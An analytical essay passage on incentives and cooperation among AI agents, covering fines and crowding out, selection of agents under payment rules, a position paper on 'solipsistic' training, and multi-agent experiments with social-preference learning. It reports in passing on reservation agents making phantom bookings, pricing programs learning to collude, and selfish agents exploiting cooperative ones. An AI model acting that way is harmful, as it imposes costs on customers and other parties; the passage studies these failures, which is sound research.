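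Incentives can also support goodwill. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect children from its 32 leisure centres. According to Deschamps and Pénin, late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the cost of lateness. But the fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents may have accepted the fine as fair, or they may have known that harsher penalties could follow, so the result fits both explanations of the Haifa study. Because the town made these changes together, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

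Even where penalties crowd out goodwill, relying on goodwill can be more dangerous. Suppose 95 of 100 agents are considerate and do no harm, while the other 5 each do harm H unless something stops them. A penalty would make all 100 selfish but limit each to a smaller harm h. The penalty reduces total harm if 5H is greater than 100h, which means H must be more than 20 times h. Saving half an hour of a teacher's time may not justify the penalty, but preventing the deletion of somebody's only backup could. Brennan and Buchanan's argument for cynical models is strongest for harms of this second kind.

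### Incentives in an agent's context

Rules could affect AI agents in two ways. An agent may read about an incentive in its instructions and respond to it without any change to the underlying model. Alternatively, a developer may change the model by training it to succeed under a rule, or keep only the models that already do.

Reading about a fine could change how an agent interprets its situation, an effect Bowles calls framing. Language models can be sensitive to such cues. In the collective-risk game described earlier, a selfish goal in the prompt almost eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless contributions. But telling a model to be selfish is different from telling it about a fine, so this doesn't show that a fine would crowd out cooperation. The experiment in which language models signed contracts doesn't show it either, because the models already had instructions to maximise their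 own points.

Researchers could adapt the day-care study by giving copies of a model the same task with no fine, a small fine or a large one, and then removing the fine. Every version of the task should state the worst possible sanction, so that a fine doesn't reveal how lenient the platform is. The task should also be unfamiliar, because the model may have been trained on text about the day-care study and could repeat its result.

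The removal stage would need two versions, one in which the agent keeps its old transcripts and one in which it starts a new conversation with no record of the fine. The fine might go on affecting an agent that keeps its transcripts, but an agent with no record of it wouldn't remember it as a person would. An operator might therefore be able to undo crowding out by clearing an agent's memory, which the managers in Haifa could not do with parents.

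### Training and selection under a rule

Training can have longer-lasting effects. Bowles argues that if incentives let selfish people exploit civic-minded ones, others are less likely to copy the civic-minded. Similarly, if selfish agents can exploit cooperative ones, cooperative agents could become rarer when developers keep the agents that earn most.

In the data swap with a payment of 0.5, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0.5 and the defector gets 4.5. Selecting for high earnings would remove such cooperators. With a payment of 3, the cooperator gets 3 and the defector gets 2, so selection favours cooperation. *CoopEval* found both patterns in a simulated population. As better earners spread, cooperation almost disappeared in single encounters but became complete when agents could sign contracts. Whether a rule designed for self-interested agents produces more of them therefore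 depends partly on whether it stops them from profiting by defecting.

Even a rule that works can leave agents dependent on it. Under the payment of 3, considerate and selfish agents both earn most by cooperating, so selection does not separate them. If the platform later drops the payment, the selfish agents have a reason to defect. Bowles describes an experiment by Falkinger and colleagues in which an incentive greatly increased people's contributions to a public good. When the same people later played without the incentive, they contributed 26% less than people who had never had it.

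### The argument about training in a fixed world

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues claim in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (June 2026) that current training methods prepare AI systems for a world that doesn't react to them. Four of the five authors work at Google DeepMind. The paper calls training "solipsistic" when it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Models learn from a fixed body of text and then from a fixed reward model, and developers judge them on fixed tests.

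In the standard formal model of such training, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ doesn't depend on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). After deployment, the agent is in a game with people, institutions and other programs that adapt to its policy, so these probabilities change with the policy. The more aggressively the agent exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

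Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues imagine three competing reservation systems that secure restaurant seats by making phantom bookings. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. Customers face high prices and fully booked restaurants with empty tables, although each system does what its designers asked.

The paper gives two reasons why a better model of the other players wouldn't solve this. First, the model's forecasts could be wrong, because a powerful new system creates situations that have never occurred before and the others may respond to its predictions. Second, even an accurate forecast would not give a system the right to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it. The paper also rejects the idea that competition will produce cooperation by itself. Competition usually does so only when identifiable partners deal with each other repeatedly,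 and AI agents can be anonymous or change through retraining.

The argument identifies a real gap in testing but supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. In the paper, "cooperation" means the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. A system that ignores how others respond to it is almost by definition bad at taking part in that process, but it may still put weight on others' payoffs. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 learned largely from fixed text, yet Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the 25-model study described earlier.

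The evidence also leaves it unclear what training should replace the current methods. The position paper relies on theory and other researchers' findings, and offers no new comparison of agents trained in fixed and reactive worlds. In one of its examples, pricing programs learned to collude while their rivals were also adapting. The programs treated those rivals as part of the environment, as the paper's critique would predict, but the example shows that practice with adaptive partners is not enough. The paper's doubts about prediction are also stronger in some places than in others. It describes the reactions of people, institutions and algorithms as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", and a designer who knows the kind of reaction to expect can include it in training. The point about legitimacy concerns what people should allow a system to do, not whether it would cooperate.

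### Training agents to care about others

Developers could instead choose the disposition directly and reward each agent partly for how the others are doing. Earlier methods did this by letting agents read one another's rewards, which is possible in a simulation but rarely outside it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, propose a method that doesn't require this information. It works as follows:

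1. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does.
2. During training, it also sees the others' observations and actions. It applies its prediction to them, in effect asking what it would have earned in their place.
3. It keeps a running total of these estimates for each agent.
4. It uses the totals in a social preference. A benevolent agent values the others' average total. An inequity-averse agent loses utility when it is behind others or ahead of them.

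Mohamed and colleagues either add the social preference to the agent's reward or use it to adjust how strongly training reinforces each action. Some versions also estimate the future reward the agent could expect if it were in another agent's position.

The method was tested in three simulated games. In one, Clean Up, five agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. Apples stop growing if the river fills with waste, but an agent earns nothing for cleaning it, and ordinary self-interested learners rarely do. Agents with self-referenced preferences produced about as many apples as agents that could see the true rewards, and sometimes divided them far more evenly.

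Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards produced the most apples, about 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. When benevolent agents used their own estimates of the rewards to adjust training, the poorest got 83 apples. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and a look-ahead each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about 270 apples. Their total was 12% below that of the benevolent agents that saw the true rewards.

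Seeing true rewards misled inequity-averse agents. An agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With a strong aversion to being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether. The look-ahead corrects this misjudgement, but the agents with true rewards didn't have it in the main comparison, so the improvement doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards. When agents could see only part of the map, the look-ahead led inequity-averse agents to react to inequalities that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed.

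### When agents value goods differently

An agent that judges others by its own reward will misjudge them if they want different things. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild case in which two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The other three would underestimate how much those two gained from eating. For each type of preference, the best self-referenced version still left the poorest agent better off than the version with true rewards did, and total reward was similar.

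None of the agents accounted for the difference in value, whether or not they saw the true rewards. The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. Giving them more apples would have raised the total reward.

However, all five agents still wanted apples. Suppose instead that one shopping agent's customer cares only about fast delivery and another's cares only about price. The first agent could give up a delivery slot that is worthless to the second and count this as a kindness. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not cover agents rewarded for different events. Bounds that depend on a regard weight may not apply to such agents either, because they assume that agents weigh what others actually receive.

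### When considerate agents meet selfish ones

The main experiments only test agents with the same kind of preference learning together, so they do not show what happens when a selfish agent joins them. By the paper's definition, a single defector could exploit the cooperation these games require.

The considerate agent may lose its individual guarantee, as it can in the data swap when its partner is selfish. A benevolent agent in Clean Up could also keep cleaning for agents that only eat. After training, it acts on what it observes and no longer estimates how much others earn. If it never met an exploiter in training, it may not have learned to respond to one.

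Inequity aversion offers more protection. Suppose an agent subtracts *a* from its payoff for each unit it is behind its partner and *b* for each unit it is ahead. If its partner cooperates in the data swap, the agent values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5 − 5*b*, so it cooperates when *b* is above 0.4. If its partner defects, it values cooperating at −5*a* and defecting at 1, so it defects. A selfish partner defects, so in equilibrium the agent also defects and gets 1. But it still gets 0 if it wrongly expects cooperation, and two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection.

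Aversion to being behind can also lead to behaviour much like spite. In another of the games, Commons Harvest, an agent can pay 1 to hit a rival with a beam that costs the rival 50. With two agents, one that is 60 behind would cut the gap by 49 by firing, so it would fire if a, the weight it puts on being behind, were above about 0.02. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other. Their average total was −1,935, far worse than that of self-interested learners.

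Guarantees for the group may also fail, because the bounds for selfish agents in congestion games don't always hold for a mixture of considerate and selfish ones. Guarantees are even harder to state when the method adjusts the strength of reinforcement instead of the reward. Mohamed and colleagues note that this version doesn't follow the gradient of a fixed social objective, so an analyst can't simply write down what the agent maximises and look for an equilibrium.

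A developer could restore a floor on each agent's payoff by making the agent play its maximin strategy whenever its average payoff falls too low, as some of the learning algorithms described earlier do. But in Clean Up, an agent that stops cleaning to protect itself may also leave the others without apples. Rules that make exploitation unprofitable, such as the payment of 3 in the data swap, avoid this problem.
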